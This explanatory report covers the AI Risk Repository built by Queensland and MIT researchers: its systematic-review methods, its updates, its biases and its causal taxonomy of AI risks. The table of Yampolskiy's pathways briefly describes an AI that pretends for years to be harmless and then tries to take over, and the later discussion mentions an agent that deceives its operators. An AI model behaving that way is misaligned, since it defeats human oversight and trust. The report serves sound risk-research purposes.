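# University of Queensland researchers' work on AI risk taxonomies and evidence synthesis

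## The researchers, their partners and the problem they took on

Staff at the University of Queensland in Brisbane, Australia, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database of the harms that researchers, companies and governments expect from artificial intelligence. Behavioural scientists in Queensland's School of Psychology, chiefly Michael Noetel, Alexander Saeri and Jess Graham, have worked on it since 2024 with MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the technical and economic drivers of progress in computing. The database now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published documents. The two groups also keep a catalogue of mitigations, which are actions that make a risk less likely or less damaging. In June 2026 they published a survey in which 272 experts judged which risks matter most.

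### One word, several risks

The project grew out of inconsistent terminology in writing about AI risk. Many authors warn about "privacy", for example, but some mean that a language model may repeat personal details from its training text, while others mean state surveillance. These harms have different remedies. A developer can filter the training text, but only law and politics can restrain a government that watches its citizens. An auditor who passes a chatbot on "privacy" after testing it for leaks has not assessed the risk of surveillance.

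When Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) first described the database in *The AI Risk Repository*, they used "privacy" as an example of a term whose meaning varies between taxonomies. They found that taxonomies of "existential" risk also differed widely in content and construction. The same risk can also appear under different names. In a 2022 taxonomy of the risks of language models, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind filed leaks of personal data under "Information Hazards", so a reader who scanned the main headings for "privacy" would miss them.

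Psychologists use the term "jingle-jangle fallacy" for two mistakes: assuming that things are the same because they share a name (jingle), and assuming that they differ because their names do (jangle). Both mistakes are central to the case that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) make in *The AI risk repository*, the revised and published version of the paper. For the term they cite Herbert Marsh and colleagues, who warned in 2019 of the fallacy in research on self-concept and self-efficacy, two labels for what people believe about themselves and their abilities. Psychology is prone to it because nobody can observe a self-concept directly, so researchers depend on definitions and questionnaires to know whether they are studying the same thing. Much of AI risk has the same problem, because some of the harms have not happened yet and people can compare only written descriptions of them.

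Slattery and colleagues argued in 2024 that the confusion causes practical problems. Developers with no agreed list of risks are more likely to publish safety plans with gaps, and the researchers pointed to early plans from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators struggle to report on threats that nobody has described for them, and policymakers may need more outside help to understand what they have to regulate. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating technology policy, had already called shared terms and taxonomies essential in 2022.

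These arguments rest on plausibility, since the team did not measure any of the problems they describe. A company may also keep its list of risks short by choice. A plan for preventing catastrophic misuse, for example, has good reason to leave out discrimination in hiring. A common vocabulary would not lengthen such a list, but it would let an outsider quickly see what is missing. Slattery and colleagues did not expect everyone to accept their categories, and wrote that the Repository might reduce "illusory disagreements" and make real ones easier to manage.

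### Methods from health research

A taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting items, such as the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors and health departments use to record illnesses. The team hoped that others would build similar tools on its database. The categories in a sound taxonomy do not overlap, together cover everything being classified, and are few enough to be usable. A risk framework here means a published document that proposes its own classification or structured list of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues judged that the existing frameworks generally failed to meet the criteria for a sound taxonomy and that most had no theoretical basis.

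An evidence synthesis combines what many existing documents or studies report, using a method described fully enough for someone else to repeat. The strictest common form is the systematic review, in which reviewers plan a search, write down their rules for including documents and account for everything they left out. In a narrative review, an expert summarises the literature without these steps. Medicine came to prefer systematic reviews because a doctor who reads three convenient trials of a drug may reach a different conclusion from one who reads all thirty. Most of the AI risk frameworks that the team collected rested on narrative reviews, and few of their authors explained in detail how they had arrived at the categories.

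One exception was a systematic review of the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It was by Scott McLean of the University of the Sunshine Coast, also in Queensland, with Paul Salmon and colleagues. Slattery and colleagues, who later used a similar method, included the review among four known papers they used to check that their search was working, and added its risks to their database. McLean and Salmon later took part in the expert survey and are listed among its authors.

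The method for building the taxonomies also came from health research. In best-fit framework synthesis, researchers sort their material into an existing taxonomy and revise the categories until the material fits. Carroll and colleagues published a worked example in 2011, in a review of people's views about taking substances to prevent disease. The method is attractive in a new field because it is faster than inventing every category from scratch. But the starting taxonomy can influence how researchers interpret their material, a risk the team acknowledged.

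Published frameworks often describe a risk as something the AI does, but Slattery and colleagues observed that reducing it requires people to act differently when they design, deploy or use the system. This gave behavioural scientists another reason to take an interest, since their field routinely works on changing what people in organisations do.

All of this research is based on texts, and nobody tested an AI system to compile the Repository. An entry shows that some author described a risk, but not how likely or severe the risk is. To estimate likelihood and severity, the partners needed a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and may change their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Noetel had already worked on both Delphi studies and systematic reviews.

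### Ready Research and the move to MIT

Noetel is an associate professor of psychology at Queensland. Saeri, who directs the project, has a doctorate in social psychology from the same university and specialises in implementation science, the study of how to get effective measures into use. Graham, a researcher on the project, trained in psychology at the University of Adelaide. These backgrounds come from MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, which lists all three at both Queensland and MIT FutureTech. The Initiative is the wider programme that now runs the Repository and its companion datasets. The 2026 version of the Repository paper lists a fourth Queensland author, Emily Grundy, who has since left the team and appears among the alumni on MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team* page.

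The two main people on the project at MIT are Neil Thompson, who directs FutureTech and supervises the work, and Peter Slattery, first author of the Repository paper. Slattery has a doctorate in information systems from the University of New South Wales and worked in behavioural research in Australia before joining MIT.

Ready Research connects most of the researchers. Slattery set it up to pursue "critical but neglected research topics", according to BehaviourWorks Australia, the behaviour-change research organisation that employed him as a research fellow. The EA Forum's *Ready Research* page first described it as a group of volunteers doing behavioural science, and later as a provider of research, training and communication services. Ready Research says it has a consulting team and an academic team, which Noetel leads from the University of Queensland. Its stated aims include reducing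 existential risk and improving global health.

Those aims, and the forum itself, belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to work out how to do the most good and has long treated catastrophic risks from AI as a priority. Readers might therefore expect the catalogue to favour such risks. The team's method partly guards against this, because they recorded each risk as its original author had presented it, and discrimination and toxic content appeared in 71% of the frameworks in the first edition. The team still had room for judgement in choosing which documents to include.

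The Queensland researchers had studied public attitudes to AI before the Repository appeared. In March 2024, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported a nationally representative survey in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* and urged the Australian government to do more. The search for the Repository's documents took place the next month. When the database came out in August, OODA Loop's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks* (2024) reproduced an interview in which Slattery was still an "incoming postdoc" at MIT FutureTech. The likeliest explanation of the partnership is that a group of Australian collaborators gained a base at MIT as Slattery moved there. This is an inference from dates and affiliations, since the partners' own accounts mostly explain why they built the database.

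Slattery said the team had set out to study how organisations were responding to the risks of AI and wanted a complete list of risks to use as a checklist. The existing classifications were "like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle", each useful but incomplete. In an interview for MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), he gave three reasons for creating the Repository: to support the team's own research, to give newcomers an overview, and to let people already in the field see where their work overlapped.

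### What Queensland contributed

The paper's ten authors stayed the same between August 2024 and March 2026, but the number who listed the University of Queensland as an affiliation rose from two to four. In the August 2024 version, only Noetel and Graham listed the university. Saeri and Grundy listed MIT FutureTech and Ready Research, and Slattery was the corresponding author. By March 2026, Saeri, Grundy, Graham and Noetel all listed both Queensland and MIT FutureTech, and Noetel had become the corresponding author.

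Statements of who did which task are a better guide. The table gives these statements for the 2026 Repository paper and for the expert survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It counts people as Queensland researchers if they had a University of Queensland affiliation in 2026, even if they also had one at MIT.

| Task | Repository: Queensland | Repository: others | Expert survey: Queensland | Expert survey: MIT |
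|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the study | Saeri, Grundy, Noetel | Slattery, Thompson | Saeri | Slattery, Thompson |
| Method | Saeri, Grundy, Graham, Noetel | Slattery | Noetel | Slattery |
| Collecting data | Saeri, Grundy, Graham | Slattery | Saeri, Graham | Slattery |
| Analysis | Saeri, Grundy, Graham | Slattery | Graham, Noetel | none |
| First draft | Saeri, Noetel | Slattery | Noetel | none |
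| Project administration | Saeri, Noetel | Thompson | Saeri, Graham, Noetel | none |
| Supervision | Noetel | Thompson, Uuk, Dao, Pour, Casper | none | Thompson |
| Raising funds | not stated | not stated | none | Thompson |

Queensland researchers carried out most of the expert survey. Noetel and Graham did the analysis and Noetel wrote the first draft, while Slattery and Thompson helped to conceive the study and Thompson raised the money. Most of the more than 150 other authors were experts who had answered the survey. The work on the Repository was shared more evenly, with Slattery taking part in every stage from conception to draft. These roles come from the authors' own contribution statements, which don't show how many hours each person worked.

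Saeri sorted the 777 risks in the Repository's first edition by kind of harm, in three passes of 100, 100 and 577 risks, and revised the categories with colleagues after each pass. Graham then wrote the detailed descriptions of the categories. Saeri was affiliated with MIT and Ready Research at the time, so readers can learn little about this group from institutional affiliations.

The remaining people in the "others" column are Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and KU Leuven, Stephen Casper of MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, and James Dao and Soroush Pour of Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. Slattery and colleagues declared Dao's and Pour's positions at the company as a potential conflict of interest and said these had not influenced the study.

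Outside the papers, MIT gets most of the credit. MIT CSAIL's launch announcement presented the review as the work of MIT researchers and named Queensland first among their collaborators. The Initiative on the Digital Economy called it an MIT FutureTech project and did not mention Queensland, and users commonly speak of the "MIT AI Risk Repository". The University of Queensland's announcement of the expert survey, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), described Saeri, Graham and Noetel as its own researchers and Slattery and Thompson as MIT's. Neither university's description mentions the double affiliations. Queensland's involvement also varies across the work under the MIT name. Simon Mylius, an engineer at MIT FutureTech, developed and leads the Initiative's tracker of AI incidents.

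### Who paid

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the Repository. The researchers say it had no role in the design, data, analysis or reporting. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the expert survey and, as Saeri and colleagues disclose, reviewed its design. They say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. The bank's review matters a little because the survey asked which sectors of the economy are most vulnerable to AI risks, a question in which a bank has an interest, and the experts put finance among the top three. However, the review took place before any expert had answered, and the team has made the data public, so other researchers can check the analysis, though not the choice of questions.

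## How the Repository found and extracted 1,725 risks

Slattery and colleagues looked for frameworks using a rapid systematic review, a faster form that reduces some of the checking. In April 2024 they registered the review's protocol, or plan, on the Open Science Framework, a public site where researchers deposit plans before they begin. Anyone can compare the plan with the finished paper, so researchers cannot easily change their rules after seeing the results.

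### The search and the rules for inclusion

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, which host papers posted before peer review. The servers were arXiv, the Social Science Research Network, Research Square, TechRxiv, medRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv.

The search returned a record only if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term from each of three groups. The first group covered the technology ("artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"), the second the type of document ("framework", "review" or any word beginning with "taxonom"), and the third the danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard"). The team chose these terms after trials, aiming to find most of the relevant papers without too many others. The search could still miss a paper on the ethical challenges of machine learning if its abstract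 never mentioned "AI" or "risk". This gap matters because some of the frameworks that the team eventually included referred to "AI ethics" or "social impacts" instead of risks.

To qualify, a document had to propose a structured classification of AI risks that applied across several places and industries, which ruled out work on one country or on one sector, such as healthcare. The team excluded documents that only discussed someone else's framework because it wanted to take each risk from its original source. It also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and editorials because pilot searches suggested that these would add a lot of screening and few relevant results. It excluded documents in languages other than English because it lacked the resources to retrieve and translate them.

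After registering the protocol, the team added two exclusions and disclosed both. One removed documents about a single category of risk, such as a taxonomy made up entirely of kinds of unfair decision-making. The other removed documents that discussed sources of risk in the abstract, or how organisations should assess risk, without classifying the risks themselves. The researchers said they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents, and nothing suggests that they were aiming for a particular result. But excluding single-category documents makes the database less useful, because people who study algorithmic bias or biological weapons in depth often write only about that risk. The Repository therefore lacks the most detailed taxonomies of those risks and holds the shorter versions that appear in general lists.

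The team also had to use judgement in applying the rules. It kept Steimers and Schneider's 2022 paper, *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*. The additions listed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) include an article by Ferrara on malicious uses of generative AI and one by Coghlan and Parker on harm to nonhuman animals, both narrower than most of the collection. Including them is defensible, since malicious use covers everything from fraud to propaganda, but a stricter reviewer might have excluded them.

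### Screening with a model that ranks

The searches and expert suggestions produced 17,288 different records. Two members of the team screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, open-source software for systematic reviews. A reviewer first labels some records as relevant or irrelevant, and the software trains a model on those labels to rank the unread records by likely relevance. It shows the reviewer the top-ranked record and can update the ranking after each new label. Relevant papers therefore tend to come up early, and the reviewer can stop once only irrelevant ones remain.

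The screeners started by labelling a random sample of 264 records, and then each worked in a separate project. The first model scored records by their words, giving most weight to those that were frequent in one record and rare in the others (TF-IDF). It then treated each word as separate evidence for or against relevance (naive Bayes).

A ranking does not tell reviewers when to stop. For that the team used a procedure called SAFE, which Boetje and van de Schoot published in 2024. It sets four conditions for stopping:

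- the reviewers have found every paper on a list of key papers drawn up in advance
- they have screened at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant
- they have screened more than 10% of all the records
- the last 50 records they screened were all irrelevant

The aim is to catch 95% of the relevant records without reading thousands of unlikely ones.

The team met every condition except the one about key papers. It had listed four: McLean's review of the risks of artificial general intelligence, Weidinger's taxonomy for language models, Steimers and Schneider's paper, and a taxonomy of "societal-scale" risks by Critch and Russell. Three had come up, but the fourth was several thousand records further down the ranking, which the researchers blamed on a bug in the model.

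To address this problem, SAFE has reviewers switch to a different kind of model and continue screening. The second model was a neural network with two hidden layers. It used sBERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, instead of word counts, so it could match papers that put similar ideas in different words. After it was trained on the team's existing labels, both screeners found the missing paper within the first two records. They continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. Finally, they looked for mistakes among records they had rejected.

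Without the list of key papers, the team would have met all the remaining conditions and stopped, with no sign that the ranking had failed. The same fault may also have given low rankings to relevant papers that weren't on the list, though the second model would probably have moved most of them up too.

The team screened 7,945 records and left 9,343 unread, more than half of the total. Reviewers in many fields now accept this practice, and tests on existing collections support it. But the 95% target applies only to records that the search returned, so it does not measure how many relevant documents the search missed.

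Before they began, the two screeners independently judged the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 of them (91%). This is a weak test because eligible documents were so rare that the sample may not have contained any, and two people who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. At the next stage, one person read the full text of 91 documents and a second checked 10% of them. They agreed on every document checked, but that was only about nine.

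### Where the first 43 documents came from

The team included 43 of those 91 documents. The database search supplied 21. Another 13 came from the reference lists of included documents and from later work that cited them. The team found the last 9 by sending its preliminary list to the listed documents' authors and other specialists and asking what was missing.

The systematic search therefore found just under half of the first edition. Reports by companies and governments often do not appear in academic indexes, and the search terms had the gaps described above. The team also followed citations and consulted experts, as reviewers do because searches miss things. Still, a group that repeated only the search would get a much smaller collection, and one that consulted different experts would get a somewhat different one.

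Two of the 43 documents contained no risks that the team could classify. One was a 2024 article by Sharma about the benefits and concerns of AI. The other was a report by the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore on a model that classifies credit risk. Both still count towards the current total of 74 documents.

### Copying out the risks

Five members of the team extracted the risks into a spreadsheet. For each risk, they entered the name and description of the category and any subcategory, the page number, and details of the document. They refined the spreadsheet by testing it on random selections of articles. Then they worked individually and met regularly to settle difficult cases.

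They kept the authors' own wording as far as they could. This practice comes from grounded theory, in which researchers build concepts from their material and try not to impose a theory on it. It suits a project about inconsistent terms, because translating every risk into the team's own vocabulary would have hidden the inconsistency they wanted to study. But it also means vague or careless descriptions enter the database unchanged. For instance, a framework may describe discrimination as something that "the model generates", even if its authors hold the developers responsible. Slattery and colleagues warn that including a risk in the Repository does not mean they endorse how its authors framed it or how important they thought it was.

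Only one person extracted each risk. Medical reviewers often have two people independently extract the same study to catch errors, and the lack of a second extractor is one of the main shortcuts in this review. It probably matters little for frameworks that number their risks, since two people would copy out almost the same entries. Where authors discuss risks in running text, one reader might find eight and another fifteen. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links each risk to its source with quotations and page numbers, so users can check individual entries.

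Once the risks were in the spreadsheet, the team sorted them by best-fit framework synthesis, starting from two published taxonomies.

### Updates since 2024

The team calls the Repository a living database because they add new frameworks after publication. Specialists and members of the public suggest documents through an online form or by email. At least one reviewer checks each suggestion against the inclusion rules. A single author then extracts and classifies the risks and brings unclear cases to the rest of the team. The spreadsheet includes a public record of what the team has accepted and rejected.

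The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history of the four versions. The table adds exact totals from Slattery and colleagues where available.

| Version | Date | Documents added | Total documents | New entries, as announced | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | about 770 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | about 300 | over 1,000 |
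| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | about 600 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | about 200 | 1,725 |

The announced figure for version 4 does not match the totals, which differ by only 113. Rounding cannot explain a gap that large, and the paper's more exact figures are safer to use.

Slattery and colleagues posted the paper's first preprint on 14 August 2024 and a revision on 10 April 2025, but the revision's abstract still gave the original totals of 777 risks and 43 taxonomies. The journal *Patterns* published the final version, with the version 4 totals, on 30 March 2026. Several totals for the same database are therefore in circulation, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative advises people to check the current count before quoting one.

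In December 2024 the team planned to publish an update every quarter through 2025, but it published two, in April and December. As of June 2026 the project's website still listed 74 frameworks.

By March 2025 the team had accepted 22 of 44 suggested documents. Between then and December 2025 it accepted 9 of 78, or about one in nine. The obvious interpretation is that the Repository is nearly complete, so most new suggestions are repeats or fall outside the rules.

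That may be partly right, but the acceptance rate also depends on who sends suggestions. The first batch arrived when the database still had prominent gaps. Version 2 added several government frameworks, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to generative AI risks. As the project became better known, it may have drawn suggestions from people less familiar with its rules. Writers on AI risk may also have turned to narrower subjects that the team excludes. Anyone could test these explanations by counting the reasons for rejection in the public record.

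The most recently accepted documents suggest that the search was incomplete, because many of them are older work. Five of the nine in version 4 had come out in 2023 or 2024, so earlier rounds had missed them or passed them over. One was a well-known discussion paper on advanced AI that the UK government prepared for its 2023 AI Safety Summit. At least six of the thirteen in version 2 also predated 2024, including a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

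### Whose frameworks get in

Suggestions account for 40 of the 74 documents, 9 from experts in 2024 and 31 since then. The Repository's contents therefore depend heavily on whom the team asked and who decided to write in. People who have written frameworks are well placed to spot omissions, but they are likely to know best the work of people who think about AI as they do. Those the team thanks for feedback include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Andrew Critch, Bernd Wirtz, who studies AI in public administration, and two research centres on AI governance and existential risk, GovAI and CSER. Most of these people and groups work on AI safety or governance, though the acknowledgements do not show who suggested which document.

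Of the 43 documents in the first edition, 17 were peer-reviewed articles, 16 were preprints, 6 were conference papers and 4 were other reports. All but four came out after 2020. The corresponding authors, who handle questions about a paper, were mostly in the United States (12), China (8), the United Kingdom (6) and Germany (5). Others were in nine more countries, none of them in Africa. Of these authors, 26 were affiliated with universities, 11 with industry, and 6 with governments, international bodies or non-governmental organisations. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, produced five of the documents, more than any other organisation.

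Coverage of different types of AI was similarly uneven. Nineteen documents did not define AI, ten covered large language models and six covered generative AI. The researchers noted in 2024 that few frameworks dealt with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Version 4 partly corrected this by adding frameworks on robots and on AI systems that conduct scientific experiments.

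China was the second-largest source in the first edition despite the English-only rule, because Chinese researchers often publish in English. Later updates added a governance framework from a Chinese national standards committee and another from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The rule excludes work that exists only in another language, so a list of risks that a Brazilian regulator published in Portuguese would not qualify, even if it covered problems that no English document mentioned.

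In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make a similar objection to AI risk debates in general. They argue that what experts present as objective risk reflects human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that technical taxonomies draw attention away from rights and remedies. Gathering 74 documents reduces the influence of any one group's choices, and many of those documents discuss discrimination and inequality. But people whom AI has already harmed seldom publish risk frameworks. The Repository covers the rejection of a tenant by automated screening only if an academic, company or official has written about that kind of case. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have probably missed risks that their sources missed.

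### What the number counts

When the Repository launched, MIT CSAIL called it a "living database of 700+ risks posed by AI". The 2026 paper refers to 1,725 "distinct risks". The team defined a risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI, but it counted categories and subcategories in published documents. The entries therefore include both "Privacy risks" and the more specific "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", from Weidinger's taxonomy.

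Many entries describe the same danger because the team kept duplicates to preserve how each document presented its risks. The collection includes three related taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and two frameworks by Wirtz and colleagues. When a group publishes a revised list, the total rises even if the group has identified no new danger.

The total also depends on how finely authors divide their subject. The first 43 documents contributed an average of 18 entries each, while the nine added in April 2025 contributed more than 60 each. In December 2024, the team added thirteen documents, including a taxonomy that Zeng and colleagues built from government regulations and company policies. That taxonomy alone has more than 300 categories, but the whole update produced only about 300 new entries, so the team must have recorded the taxonomy in less detail than its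 authors used. This was sensible, since one very detailed document would otherwise have outweighed the rest, but the total could easily have been hundreds higher.

The team later discarded 87 of the 1,725 entries because they did not meet its own definition of a risk, leaving 1,638. In the first edition, it discarded 43 entries and found another 65 too vague to classify by cause. Part of the difficulty is that only three of the first 43 documents defined "risk", each differently. Steimers and Schneider defined it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, Tan and colleagues as the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood, and Hendrycks and Mazeika as the product of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability.

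The total counts risks described in the frameworks, whether or not they have happened. A few frameworks start from real events. Li and colleagues based theirs on 499 reported incidents involving generative AI, and a report from the US research organisation MITRE drew on 135 incidents with chatbots. Others, such as Chin's 2025 analysis of how AI could cause catastrophes, describe possible paths to events that have not occurred. The MIT AI Risk Initiative records reported incidents in a separate tracker and asks users to keep them apart from predicted risks.

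## Classifying risks by cause

The team sorted the extracted risks by cause and by kind of harm. To classify causes, they built the Causal Taxonomy, which coders use to decide whether people or an AI system cause a risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release.

### Starting from an existing model

For both taxonomies the team used best-fit framework synthesis, which Carroll, Booth and Cooper introduced in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis* (2011). Carroll, Booth and Cooper had a tight deadline for their review of views on aspirin, vitamins and similar substances, so they started from a published model of women's decisions about vitamin and mineral supplements, developed in a project in Bolivia.

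Two years later, Carroll, Booth and colleagues set out the procedure more fully in *"Best fit" framework synthesis* (2013):

1. Reviewers search for published models of the subject and, separately, for the studies they want to review.
2. They reduce the chosen model to a list of themes and define each one.
3. They code the findings of every study against the list.
4. They collect the findings that fit nowhere, look for themes among them, and add or revise categories.
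5. They work out how the themes relate to one another, compare the result with the starting model and explain the differences.

In the 2011 review, most findings fitted the Bolivian model. Few concerned cost or access, probably because most of the studies came from richer countries. The reviewers added themes that the model lacked, including age, gender and the physical properties of the substances. At first, two reviewers sometimes put the same passage under different themes. They became consistent only after agreeing on what each theme meant.

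Dixon-Woods warned in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies* (2011) that reviewers who have invested heavily in a starting model may unconsciously protect it and neglect evidence that challenges it. Carroll and colleagues had some protection against this bias in their second example, a review of employees' views on workplace programmes for giving up smoking. They found five equally relevant models, so they merged them. Two reviewers then coded every study independently.

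Slattery and colleagues used a quicker method. They started each taxonomy from a single published one, and after some trials one person coded each risk and discussed difficult cases with the team. They chose the starting taxonomies from the documents they were about to sort, which made a good fit slightly more likely. The effect was probably minor, since the first edition included 43 documents.

### Why one taxonomy was not enough

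The team wanted a single classification, but the published frameworks fell into two types that were hard to combine. Some describe antecedents (how, when or why a risk comes about), while others describe outcomes (particular hazards and harms).

"Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" is a broad category, and "Noisy Training Data" is a narrow one. The mistake could be noisy data, a programming error or a badly chosen goal, so filing a risk under the broad category shows little about what might go wrong. The narrow category has no place for a warning that does not mention data.

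The researchers therefore built two taxonomies, one by harm and one by cause, and placed each risk in both. Readers can combine them, for example to find every risk of discrimination that authors describe as deliberate. The team developed the harm taxonomy from Weidinger's taxonomy of language-model risks, and the causal taxonomy from a short paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

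### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Yampolskiy believed that *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, which he posted in 2015, was the first systematic attempt to classify how an AI system becomes dangerous. He thought the robot rebellion of science fiction was probably the least likely way for this to happen, and worried most about people building harmful systems on purpose. Slattery and colleagues, who date the paper to its 2016 publication, chose it because it was simple, covered a wide range of causes, defined its categories well enough and had about 120 citations, the fifth most of any document in their collection.

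Yampolskiy's table has two rows for timing and four columns for causes. He counted the first three causes as external to the AI system and the fourth as internal. The examples below are his.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | (a) Someone sabotages a system while others are developing it | (c) Designers give a system goals that conflict with human values | (e) People extract a complete AI from a signal from space | (g) A system improves itself and develops goals of its own |
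| After deployment | (b) A hacker reverses a system's goal, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it | (d) A system mishears a spoken command | (f) A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept a system friendly | (h) An AI pretends for years to be harmless, then tries to take over |

According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the table is meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, including those that are unlikely or would cause little damage. It therefore has a cell for design flaws and another for cosmic rays.

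Yampolskiy acknowledged that problems can enter a system both before and after deployment, and that the line between the two is very blurry for a system that keeps improving itself. He also wrote that most of the problems would fit several cells, and that he had put each where he thought it most likely to occur.

The table is also narrower than the Repository needed. Yampolskiy classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous, but many of the risks in the Repository, such as unemployment and the energy use of data centres, come from systems that work as their makers intended.

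### Three rounds of revision

Before coding anything, Slattery and colleagues split Yampolskiy's columns into two variables. "Cause" could be internal, external, both or unclear. "Intent" could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear. Timing could be before deployment, after deployment, both or unclear, so the three variables gave 80 possible combinations.

This first version was poor at classifying AI systems that act on their own. It labelled both of Yampolskiy's "independent" pathways as internal and unintentional. But his example for path (h) is an AI that hides its plans until it can take over, which is deliberate behaviour in any ordinary sense.

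In the first round, three members of the team coded a set of risks and found several problems. "Cause" was too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of what causes a risk. The coders had been noting who or what acted, so they renamed the variable "Actor" and gave it the levels AI, human, other and ambiguous. "Other" was for actors that were clearly neither a person nor an AI (one paper mentioned aliens), while "ambiguous" was for sentences that left the actor unclear. They had used "environmental" only when nobody was acting, so they moved it from intent to actor. They also replaced "unclear" with "ambiguous" throughout, because "unclear" was easy to confuse with "unintentional".

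Two members of the team coded more risks in the second round and decided that the scheme was too elaborate. Most clearly described risks fell into one of two main levels for each variable, such as AI or human. They kept those two levels and put everything else into a third, "Other". This cut the number of combinations to 27, but it also merged "other" and "ambiguous" again, which the first coders had asked to separate.

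*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) had already simplified the classification of AI risks to four categories, based on whether a malicious person caused them and whether they arose before or after deployment. These categories don't cover an AI system that does harm in pursuit of its own goal. A coder using the Causal Taxonomy can classify that risk by choosing both "AI" and "intentional".

The third round was a review by four experts and potential users. One objected that "Actor" blurred the difference between AI agents and AI tools, arguing that people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "Entity". Two coders had found the definitions of intent thin and circular, so the team rewrote them. Another suggestion was to record each risk's severity and probability because policymakers care about both, but the team left that for future work.

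Changing "Actor" to "Entity" only partly answered the objection. The final definition still attributes a risk to AI if it results from "a decision or action" by the system. Many readers would hesitate to say that a language model makes a decision when it repeats someone's address, but the coder has to put this in the same category as an autonomous agent that deceives its operators.

### What the categories mean

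| Variable | Level | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by people causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | Something else causes the risk, or the cause is ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
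| | Other | The author does not clearly specify the intent |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before release |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs once the trained system is in use |
| | Other | The author does not clearly specify when the risk occurs |

Coders choose one level for each variable. If a risk fits both main levels, they choose "Other". One example from Slattery and colleagues is a warning that the complex software tools used to develop language models could bring threats, with no indication of who or what would exploit them, so the entity is "Other". In another, an AI system may infringe people's privacy through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws. This could happen on purpose or by accident, so the intent is "Other". A third covers the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need. Both training and use consume these resources,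 so the timing is "Other".

Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, and the team took it to mean use by end users, not only by developers. By that definition, any damage a model does while only its developers are using it happens before deployment.

The "intentional" category includes more than malicious acts. An employer who replaces staff with software expects them to lose their jobs, even if the aim was only to cut costs, so a coder could reasonably call the loss intentional. Authors describe such harms in different ways, and coders classified 35% of the entries on inequality and worsening employment as intentional, 22% as unintentional and 43% as "Other".

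### Two examples

Using a language model to write fake news for political gain is a human, intentional and post-deployment risk, because a person decides to do it, expects readers to be deceived, and uses a model that is already available. It also fits clearly under path (b) in Yampolskiy's table, and most cases of deliberate misuse are equally easy to classify.

Suppose a developer trains a model on internet text that includes a woman's home address. The model memorises the address and, months after release, gives it to a stranger. The disclosure is unintentional, but the other two variables are harder to classify, because the developer chose the text while the model produced the answer, and the harm came after release from a cause in training.

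The definitions leave the timing of a risk unclear, because a risk can "occur" when someone creates the fault or when the fault does harm. Slattery and colleagues give coding errors that leave a model vulnerable as an example of a pre-deployment risk, although an attacker might exploit them only after release. By the same reasoning, a memorised address would be a pre-deployment risk.

The coders followed each author's wording, so accurate descriptions of the same leak could be coded in three different ways. The description "models leak personal data" would naturally be coded as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. If an author instead writes that developers train models on personal data without permission, the entity becomes human and the timing may become pre-deployment. If an author explains both steps, the coder is more likely to choose "Other".

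The Repository's privacy entries show this kind of spread. Coders classified 60% of them as caused by AI, 26% by humans and 14% by "Other". For timing, 56% were post-deployment, 13% pre-deployment and 31% "Other". The most common pairing, AI and unintentional, accounts for only 42%. Part of the variation reflects real differences between risks, since the category also includes attackers who deliberately extract private data and systems that guess sensitive facts about their users, but some of it must come from how authors chose to describe the risks.

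### The results

The coders classified 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) by cause. The table compares the results with those of the first edition. The 2026 figures for "Other" are 100% minus the total for the main levels.

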